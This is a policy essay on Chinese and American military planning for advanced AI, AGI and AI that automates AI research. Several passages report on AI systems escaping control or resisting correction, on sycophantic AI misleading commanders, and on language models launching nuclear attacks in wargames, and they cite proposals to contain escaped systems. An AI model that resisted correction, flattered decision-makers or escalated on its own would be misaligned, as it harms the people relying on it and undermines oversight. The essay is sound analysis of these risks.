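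PLA writers would still leave some command decisions to people. Iida describes a proposal by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science that divides authority by level. It would give AI systems command authority in air, missile and network defense, where humans may react too slowly, except in politically sensitive or unusually complex cases. AI could also take over part of campaign planning, such as allocating resources. At the strategic level, AI would only assist humans, however good it became. Humans would decide when to start and stop fighting and would control weapons capable of mass casualties.

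Li Minghai goes further and imagines AI that could eventually make strategic decisions without humans. Iida found that the belief that humans should have the final say at high levels was still firmly entrenched, though the debate had not reached a consensus. Kania had suggested in 2017 that the PLA might be less reluctant than the United States to take humans out of the loop. Iida's and Kania's views are compatible if the PLA automates the firing of interceptors but leaves the decision to go to war to people. That division would be hard to maintain in a crisis, because an automatic exchange of fire at sea could leave political leaders with very little time to decide whether they were at war.

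### Two surveys of the writing

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) is a preliminary analysis of intelligentized warfare based on articles by Chinese writers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who work at the American research organization CNA, expect the wide adoption of AI and autonomous weapons to bring a new revolution in military affairs. They describe a PLA that is working out what a battlefield dominated by both would look like. The study came out in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, so the Chinese writers had little reason to think about language models that could write code or plans.

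In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the Japanese colonel Koichiro Takagi reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. The paper appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal of the US National Defense University. Takagi wanted to see what followed Xi's three mentions of intelligentization at the party congress in October 2022. Reading a full year of articles prevents an analyst from choosing only the most alarming ones, though it still covers just one newspaper.

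More than a third of the articles, 132, discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. Of these, 40 saw a use for AI in military decisions, 27 in unmanned weapons, 14 in "cognitive domain operations" (attempts to influence what people think and feel) and 10 in following events on the battlefield. Some writers expected AI to take over command in phases. It would begin by finding similar cases in the history of war, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. They cited AI outscoring 90% of people taking the American bar exam as evidence that it might soon surpass most commanders. This is weak evidence, because a bar exam has known answers and no opponent trying to deceive the candidate.

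The writers also acknowledged many risks. Unmanned weapons might get out of control, malfunction because of biased training data, or strike first when nobody intended it. Fighting might move so quickly that politicians could not stop it from escalating. Several articles discussed problems with data, since battlefield data arrives unlabeled and the enemy will plant false information in it. Takagi concluded that the PLA understands these dangers and knows it may be overestimating AI, but is betting on AI anyway. Many writers believe that a large enough model can suddenly acquire new abilities, so they don't want to judge future AI by the faults of current systems.

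Takagi is wary of the bet and cites the air power theorists of the 1920s, who thought bombers alone could break a country's will. In the Second World War no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. But Takagi also notes that France had more and better tanks than Germany in 1940 and lost quickly, partly because it used them to support infantry. The German example supports the PLA's case for designing a new form of war, although Germany's opponents also learned to fight with tanks, and Germany lost the war despite its early advantage.

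One idea in the 2023 articles comes close to a research feedback loop, in which AI improves the methods used to build AI. Takagi reports a prediction that AI in future wars will find new tactics and then "upgrade itself at high speed", creating situations that existing theories of war can't explain. The writers may have had something like AlphaZero in mind, since they also discussed this game-playing program from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, without studying human games, but people had designed its learning method, and playing did not improve that method.

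Self-play would also be harder in war than in Go. Go has fixed rules that determine who has won, but a simulated war depends on assumptions about the enemy. If those assumptions are wrong, a system could become extremely good at beating an enemy unlike the real one. Some of the PLA writers thought that learning fast enough to keep up with a battle would also take enormous computing power, perhaps a quantum computer.

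Other articles suggested using language models to write control code for robots, which would make weapons research and production more efficient. This is a form of automated research, but it produces a better weapon rather than a better AI researcher, so the gains don't compound in the same way. PLA writers also refer to a "technological singularity", after which AI could surpass human intelligence. Takagi reports the view that people will remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future because that point is still far away.

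### The obstacles the PLA describes

Bresnick, in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. Many authors feared that China was behind the United States. They worried about collecting and managing military data, making high-end sensors, testing new systems properly and keeping communications working in an intense war. They also doubted that AI was trustworthy enough, and warned that it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops.

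Bresnick had to infer some of these problems, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a writer's career. When a paper recommended developing some technology, Bresnick treated that as evidence that the PLA lacked it. This inference is reasonable, but it may overstate the problems, because researchers everywhere recommend more work on their own subject.

Wang and colleagues found many of the same complaints in more than 100 articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. Their sources dealt mainly with the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Data was still scarce, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few recent combat records of its own to train models on. PLA researchers propose collecting more data from exercises, generating synthetic data and designing algorithms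 that can learn from less data.

Automated AI research would help with only part of the PLA's data problem. An automated researcher might invent a method that needs a tenth of the data, which would be very valuable to the PLA, but it could not work out from first principles how a particular American submarine sounds in the Philippine Sea. A country could therefore gain a large lead in AI research and still wait years for the data its weapons need.

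Officers are another obstacle. The PLA has long worried about the "five incapables", its term for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to consider advanced AI as a remedy. But an officer who struggles to judge a situation would probably also struggle to judge an AI system's advice about it. If the system is sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear, it might make a hesitant commander more confident without improving their judgment. According to the South China Morning Post, a *PLA Daily* writer called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to command decisions.

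The gap between theory and practice is still wide. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions that PLA units were using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussions of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines. Nothing the PLA has published shows that it is near the battlefield singularity, though it could be hiding its best work.

Wang and colleagues also found little about uncontrolled AI agency or escalation, although the *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi read discuss weapons getting out of control and unintended escalation. The difference may come partly from the sources, since engineers writing about target detection have little reason to discuss crises. It may also depend on what counts as losing control. Any officer would say a drone is out of control if a software failure makes it attack the wrong people. Safety researchers worry more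 about a capable system that pursues its own aims and resists correction, an idea that is much rarer in PLA writing. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether PLA researchers lack interest, leave the subject to civilians or discuss it in classified journals.

### Rong and Hu on AGI

The clearest exception is a full-page article that Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, published in *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025. The article is still an opinion piece, but Hu has spent much of his career modelling war for the PLA's most senior officers. He held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

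Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. People who expect only such improvements from AI compare it to cyberwarfare, which in their view turned out less revolutionary than many countries had hoped. Rong and Hu say AGI would react faster than people and know more, but they consider it more important that AGI would speed up science and technology. They add that AGI itself develops quickly, in short cycles, and keeps evolving.

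Rong and Hu describe about half of a research feedback loop. In their account, AGI speeds up research and AI keeps improving, but they never say that AGI would do the research that improves AGI. That would be a short step, since AI research is itself a branch of science and technology. Without it, they have no reason to ask whether progress would accelerate or stall, and they don't estimate its speed. They go on to discuss better autonomous weapons, as most PLA writing on AI eventually does.

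Rong and Hu start their discussion of war and peace with the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars come from mistaken beliefs about each side's strength or will. If AGI gives leaders better information, they should make fewer of these mistakes and perhaps fight fewer wars. Rong and Hu accept part of this, but they expect AGI's opacity to create new uncertainty and its predictions to make leaders overconfident. They also warn that AGI would favor attack so strongly that the best defense would be to strike first, which would make war more likely.

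This is a warning, not a recommendation that China strike first. The reasoning also depends on what a first strike could achieve. Each side has a reason to hurry if striking first would destroy most of the enemy's drones and command centers, but hurrying might be suicidal if the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear missiles from submarines. Rong and Hu discuss nuclear deterrence elsewhere in the article but don't analyze this case.

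They also expect AGI to spread more easily than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because it is easier to use and to build into other systems. Countries that are behind might send immature AGI weapons into battle. So although Rong and Hu expect AGI to transform war, they don't describe the first country to build it keeping a monopoly, as the United States did with atomic weapons after 1945.

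They ask whether an army could let AGI decide when to fire. Refusing would remove much of AGI's value as a deterrent, but agreeing would let machines decide who lives and dies. They mention an experiment in which language models playing a wargame launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral position. They also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and research teams that doubt whether people could supervise superintelligent AI. They leave open whether people could control a powerful AGI.

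Later they insist that AI must stay under human control and share human values. One reason they give is that people might misuse it in a moment of passion, but that seems to be a reason against leaving people in control. They propose no way of supervising a system more intelligent than its supervisors. Still, the article shows that at least some senior people in PLA education have taken the loss of control seriously, and that *PLA Daily*'s editors were willing to print their doubts.

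By early 2026 no prominent PLA article had taken up Rong and Hu's questions about uncontrollable AGI. The discussion had moved on to practical matters such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, buying AI systems, and connecting them to sensors and command networks. Few published Chinese military texts discuss self-evolving AI, and even fewer discuss AI that automates AI research. The public writing gives no sign that the PLA has a model of takeoff, though classified work might look different.

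### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Foreign analysts also disagree about whether the Chinese government wants AGI, partly because the phrase 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, a system with many uses. A chatbot that writes letters, summarizes contracts and answers customers would count as general-purpose AI but be far from AGI. A city government that promises to support 通用人工智能 may therefore only want local companies to use more chatbots.

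Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top of the Chinese state, and that the story of a race served Western companies' interests. Kyle Chan of RAND reached a similar conclusion in *Does China Care About AGI?* (2026), noting that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI. Xi didn't use the term when the party's leaders held a study session on AI in April 2025. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, set targets for AI adoption by people and businesses of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government preparing for an intelligence explosion would probably have focused more on what its best laboratories could build.

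Matthew Johnson argued the opposite for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, writing that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. But he relied heavily on the ambiguous phrase in policy documents, and much of his evidence fits general-purpose AI better than AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan have the stronger case on civilian policy, but Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into the defense sector.

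Rong and Hu's article fills a small part of that gap. Their meaning is clear because they wrote out the Chinese phrase once, then used the English letters "AGI", and discussed a system on a par with human intelligence. But the article is evidence only of what two people at a military university thought, and it mentions no program to build AGI. They ended by urging readers to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it. An armed force could do both without trying to build AGI first.

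Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's destination, and the head of the AI company Zhipu has said Zhipu exists to explore what AGI is. Chinese companies have far fewer chips than their American competitors. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Chinese government could try to make up some of the difference by pooling companies' chips, though the AI Futures Project saw no sign in 2026 of the merger it had forecast.

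A company can automate AI research whether or not the government adopts AGI as a goal, and a shortage of chips is a strong reason to use AI to find cheaper ways of training models. How much a Chinese laboratory would gain depends on how much a lack of chips limits research, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If only the largest experiments are informative, a laboratory with a tenth of its American rival's chips can run about a tenth as many of them.

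## How the US defense establishment plans for advanced AI

The United States has plenty of chips and most of the leading AI companies, but American defense officials think their department is slow to use what those companies build. This is almost the opposite of their Chinese counterparts' worry. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the department has historically under-used AI. The official plans are therefore mostly about getting commercial AI to troops and staff quickly, and contain very little about how the companies' research might change.

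### The January 2026 strategy

The main plan is the AI strategy of the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026). In this memorandum, dated January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Most of his orders are meant to save time. New commercial models must reach the department's users within 30 days of public release, and officials must make this a primary criterion when they choose suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Contracts for AI must permit "any lawful use", so that a company's usage policies can't rule out something the law allows.

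Hegseth also started seven "pace-setting projects". In one, elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI and against it. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. A third, GenAI.mil, offers leading commercial models to all three million military and civilian staff. Each project had six months to give its future users a demonstration. The armed services have taken up the same message. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink tells every leader to "dismantle barriers".

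Hegseth doesn't mention AGI or AI that improves AI in the public text of the memorandum, which also has a classified annex. The feedback loops he describes run between simulation, development and operations. For example, engineers might test a drone swarm in a simulator, fix whatever the simulated enemy exploited, and test it again. He notes that frontier models are improving with "unprecedented velocity", but treats this as a fact about the department's suppliers and doesn't discuss what causes it or how long it could last.

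Hegseth writes in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which will alarm many safety researchers. If he means alignment in their sense, he is accepting that some systems won't do what their developers intend. But he doesn't define the word, and he may mean agreement between offices, since elsewhere he uses "aligned" for policies that match one another. Either way, he names no level of risk at which the department should slow down.

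### The case for adopting fast

There is a strong argument for this approach that doesn't depend on any particular forecast of AI progress. Suppose country A's laboratories are six months ahead of country B's, but A's military takes two years to field a new model and B's takes three months. A's troops are using AI that is 24 months behind A's frontier. B's troops are using AI that is nine months behind that same frontier, six because their laboratories are behind and three because of fielding. B's troops therefore have AI that is 15 months more advanced than A's, even though B's laboratories are behind.

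If AI research then speeds up tenfold and the delays stay the same, those 15 months represent more than 12 years of progress at the old rate. A slow buyer therefore loses more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, so adoption should also concern people who expect AI to improve quickly.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made a similar point in an interview for OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). He said that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process", and compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Several other security leaders OpenAI interviewed also considered adoption the decisive factor.

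The Pentagon would also struggle to compete with the companies by building its own frontier models. Pruet and colleagues put private American investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024. The Pentagon's 2025 budget for all research, development and testing, including aircraft and missiles, was about $140 billion. It makes sense for the Pentagon to buy what others have already paid to develop and to concentrate on what only a military can supply.

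One of those things is the records from two decades of military and intelligence operations, which Hegseth lists among the American advantages and thinks no other military can replicate. Some PLA researchers complain about their own lack of combat data, so they might agree. However, American forces mostly fought insurgents in those decades, so the records may be of limited use in a naval war with China.

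The argument for adoption is weaker if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Hegseth's 30-day deadline runs from a model's public release. If a laboratory used a much better model only for its own research, the department couldn't buy it, however quickly it moved. The administration has shown interest in unreleased models, notably in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but the January strategy has no plan for a model that the department can't get.

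Fast adoption helps only if the new system works. An officer who receives an unreliable targeting model within 30 days may be worse off than one who still has last year's model and knows its faults.

### The 2026 threat assessment

AI is a major subtheme of the Annual Threat Assessment that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century." They identify China as the most capable competitor and say it aims to replace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. They also report that militaries have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that it could help design weapons.

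The assessment's section on AI doesn't mention AI that improves AI. The agencies come closest when they explain that advanced chips underpin the most advanced AI research, but they treat the chips as tools that human researchers use to train larger models. The omission is partly because the assessment deals mainly with threats in the coming year, and even the AI Futures Project doesn't expect a company to automate all its coding before 2028. An analyst could take a research feedback loop seriously and still leave it out of a one-year forecast.

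The agencies say little about what an AI lead is worth, which is harder to explain. They write that global leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", but not what the advantage consists of or how long it might last. By contrast, their section on quantum computing explains that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful machine could break the encryption that protects other countries' secrets. They also write that the American lead in AI is driving other powers to build competing AI industries, which suggests that the lead may partly undermine itself.

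The agencies are more cautious than Hegseth about autonomy. They write that people must keep control of the machines, and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy "before they are broadly deployed". Two months earlier, Hegseth had listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". An official could follow both documents if good testing took no more than 30 days, but would have to choose between them if it took longer.

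### A new name for AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition. Technology executives signed a separate accord with the administration. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

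The provisions these reporters describe are about wording. They don't require any agency to plan for superintelligence in the researchers' sense, or for AI that improves AI. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

The new name could still cause confusion. If an intelligence officer writes that a rival has "deployed super intelligence in its supply depots", the report may describe a program that orders spare parts. Someone searching for signs of a foreign superintelligence project would find thousands of similar reports. Foreign readers of American documents now have a problem similar to the one foreign analysts have with the Chinese phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

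### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has more directly instructed the Pentagon to think about AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The section is part of the annual defense policy act, which became law on December 18, 2025.

The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the department's chief AI officer. The defense secretary can add others.

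The committee has to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also analyze where AI is heading over several time horizons, including the technologies that could lead to AGI. Congress lists frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing, new chip designs and the infrastructure they would need. The committee must study what adversaries might do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop defenses. It also has to work out how advanced AI would affect commanders and how people could override the AI.

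Congress didn't define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition to explain the bill. Without a shared definition, the committee's members could spend their first meeting arguing about the term, or each could prepare for a different technology.

The section also doesn't mention AI that does AI research. Congress lists things that could go into making AGI, such as chips and algorithms, but not the possibility that AI would combine them. The committee's mandate is wide enough to cover this, since forecasting the path of AI requires judging how much AI will contribute to it, but the committee might miss the question if it only works through the list.

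The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) calculated that the committee might meet only three or four times before the deadline. They also pointed out that it has no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may delegate the work to people with less authority. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the department's plans for the committee, a request that Basumallik and colleagues considered encouraging.

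As of June 30, 2026, no public document showed that the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so both may have happened without public notice. The report due in January may be the first evidence of what the committee has done. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027. By Kokotajlo's simplest method, AI would replace a company's coders a few months later, in early 2028.

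### Who checks the systems

Section 1533 of the same act covers current AI. It requires a common method for assessing the models the department uses, but the method isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The later deadline is two years after Hegseth ordered that the department get new models within 30 days of their release. If a supplier releases a model every three months, the department could use eight of them before the first assessment is due.

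The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems used solely for research, development or testing. An AI system that designed other AI systems for the Pentagon would probably fall outside the definition until somebody deployed it for operations. Basumallik and colleagues worry that these rules exclude the department's most advanced systems, which may be the ones with the highest stakes.

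The department already has an office, the Responsible AI Division, that checks whether its use of AI is safe and lawful, but it is understaffed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on October 14, 2026, that the division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

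The division's working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had prevented it from meeting. The GAO recommended that the department address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter. Hegseth's strategy gives this small office far more to check. His emphasis on speed can't be the main cause of the lapse in meetings, which came before the strategy, or of the staffing shortage, since the February staffing figure dates from only a month after it.

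These gaps weaken the case for adoption even by its own standards. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that the military should treat responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing. An armed force learns through testing when a system fails, which an enemy will also be trying to find out.

### Two clocks

Some insiders expect AI to change much more than the official plans allow for. Generous, Cook and Pruet work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their November 2025 paper, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, describes defense planning as an attempt to keep two clocks in step. One measures how quickly a country develops its defenses, and the other how quickly science gives its enemies new ways to defeat them. A planner who orders a submarine with a service life of several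 decades is assuming that the second clock will run slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet think AI will speed up that clock so much that the assumption fails.

To illustrate this, they imagine an analyst around 2010 or 2015 who forecasts scientific progress from past trends. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, matching that through hardware alone would take 15 or 16 doublings, or until about 2045. Another AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. The analyst would have had no sound reason to expect either result so soon.

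The examples are impressive, but they were chosen because AI had succeeded. An analyst in 2015 would also have made forecasts about fields where AI has since changed little, and the paper omits those. Getting from a list of stable materials to better tank armor also requires making the materials, testing them and building a factory.

The paper's economic argument is stronger. Suppose six mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code, at a cost of over a million dollars. The authors estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. Even if each AI idea were a million times less likely to work, the agents would be the better investment. The authors call this approach "scientific strip-mining".

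It works only for problems whose answers are easy to check. Anyone can check the proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them, but a laboratory may have to train a large model to check a new way of training AI. Generous and colleagues write about science in general, and their argument may apply less well to AI research. Like Rong and Hu in China, they expect AI to speed up science but don't discuss AI speeding up its own development.

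They take loss of control seriously. They doubt that deterrence would work on an AI system outside human control, because deterrence requires an opponent who understands a threat and wants to avoid it. They recommend studying such systems on a computer with no outside connections and preparing teams to respond if one escapes. They also want more secrecy about how people detect misbehaving AI, since developers now train models on public discussions of those methods. The public text of Hegseth's strategy, signed two months later, includes none of this.

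Their largest request is for an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing power to run huge numbers of AI agents and see what an enemy might discover. Without it, they think, the United States won't know what to defend against. They offer as "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. That guess seems far too high if "breakthrough" has its usual meaning, and a national laboratory has an obvious interest in a new national computing project. Still, they have a fair point that the United States needs to try the methods itself, because no theory predicts what 100,000 agents would find.

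### What security leaders told OpenAI

Jason Pruet co-wrote the Los Alamos paper and is the lead author of OpenAI's February 2026 paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence that insiders expect rapid change. The OpenAI paper draws on many more people, though. Its interviewees include former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, former Pentagon officials Christine Fox and Colin Kahl, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny.

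Nobody Pruet and colleagues spoke to felt confident predicting the future of AI or the best response to it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the problem "massive uncertainty". Some people tell decision-makers that AI will end the human race, and others say it can't add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues worry that this leads governments to do nothing, since expensive changes look premature while experts disagree.

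They use submarines to show what might be at stake. Suppose that by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The last of the Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but detection science would already be 50 years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retires. These submarines will carry nuclear missiles, and they deter an attack only if the enemy can't find them. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a new sensor would still have to go into production before it threatened a submarine.

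A research feedback loop could be even harder to anticipate than a new sensor. Pruet and colleagues list among their uncertainties whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data center that outsiders can barely observe. A satellite can photograph the building and perhaps help estimate its power use, but it can't show whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output each country's chips can sustain and how quickly its government could redirect those chips in an emergency, and a net assessment of AI research would need both measures.

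They also argue that the exact date when much more capable AI arrives no longer matters much for deciding whether to act. The dispute has narrowed to roughly two years or ten, and both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change. This is persuasive for submarines, which nobody could redesign and rebuild in either period. It is less persuasive for the steering committee, because Congress could replace a weak committee with a better one if powerful AI is ten years away. If it is two years away, this committee may be the only one that reports in time.

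The paper's most useful distinction for a strategist is between gradual and sudden gains from AI. Suppose a country that is permanently behind could attack its rival's data centers, but would suffer 10 units of national harm as a result. If it expects the rival's gradual progress to cause it only 3 units of harm, it does better to tolerate that progress. If it expects a sudden jump that would cause it 50, it has a strong reason to attack first. Pruet and colleagues attribute the jump to added computing power, but a research feedback loop could also produce one.

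The weaker country would have to decide whether to attack without knowing which kind of progress to expect, and might attack because it feared a jump that was never going to happen. In his public strategy, Hegseth describes an "AI arms race" and promises American "dominance". He wrote it to hurry his own department, but officials in Beijing can read it as evidence of what the United States intends to do with a lead.

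## The case that the first state to automate AI research wins

Hegseth promised American dominance without explaining how a lead in AI would bring it about. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the best-known explanation in June 2024, in a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that by about 2027 AI would be able to do any job people can do remotely. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, it would then speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year later. He thought the first country with such AI could overpower all the others.

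### From a research lead to a military lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage of a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and at least 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as sensors, guided weapons and stealth.

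He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He calculates, much as Kokotajlo does, that a lead of two or three years would then be as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq, and that a few months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

The coalition, however, had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, while a laboratory that invents a better missile has only a design. Aschenbrenner expects robots to automate the factories too, so that the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year. Over ten years, an economy growing 30% a year becomes almost 14 times as large, while one growing 3% a year becomes about a third larger. But those ten years would give a rival time to respond. His better answer is that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking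 them, which doesn't require factories.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that one great power could dominate another in this way. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome them, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile launched.

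This part of the argument requires the attacker to be almost certain of stopping each warhead. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average three get through, and the attacker has only a 5% chance of stopping them all. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, it would need a success rate above 99.98% for each warhead. These odds would not apply to a single method that disabled every warhead at once, but nobody could test such a method on the real arsenal beforehand. A country could therefore be far stronger than its rival and still be deterred from attacking.

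Aschenbrenner didn't think the United States was certain to win. He judged China's best AI chips to be only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and noted that in a decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, but he thought China could easily steal them because the laboratories' security was so poor. If China copied an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first by taking fewer precautions. Being the first state to automate AI research isn't worth much if a rival can quickly steal the work. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the laboratories to tighten their security very soon.

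He also considered a long lead the best protection against losing control of the technology. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its AI systems safer, but a country two months ahead could not. He doubted that a treaty could offer the same protection, because each side would have too much to gain by breaking it. But if a few months might decide who dominates the world, a president with a two-year lead would also hear strong arguments against giving up any of it for a pause.

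*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's 2026 retrospective, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the US government to guard the technology much more closely, but it loosened export controls.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for.

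The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, rather than have the government build AGI in its own laboratory. It also wanted the defense secretary to give these companies' supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders. A company that makes electrical transformers would have to fill a DX order from a data center before an ordinary order from a hospital.

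The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition is much harder to meet than the first and is closer to superintelligence. A company could meet the first and still be years from the second, so Congress would not know when the race was over.

The recommendation gives no reason to think the winner would stay ahead, and doesn't mention AI that does AI research. The American monopoly on atomic weapons was short, partly because Soviet spies had worked inside the original Manhattan Project. But the recommendation suited the politics of the time. Two of the commissioners discussed it in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which noted that both parties were keen to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned to regulate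 AI much.

### A million programmers

In February 2025, RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd made a more careful argument in a paper on five hard problems that AGI could create for national security. In March, Mitre presented the problems to a Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), and asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans.

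Mitre's first problem is that such a model might suddenly give its owner a "wonder weapon". His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back in cyberspace. Normally, a government considering shutting down a rival's power grid has to worry about a cyberattack on its own grid. This weapon would remove that worry, though the victim might well retaliate with missiles.

A company could also put some of the million programmers to work on AI research. If half looked for flaws in foreign networks while the other half built the next model, some months later the company would have better programmers for both jobs. A rival that copied the first model would then have to defend itself against the second. Mitre doesn't make this argument in his testimony, but the case for a lasting advantage depends on it. The research half's progress would depend on how many chips it had for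 experiments.

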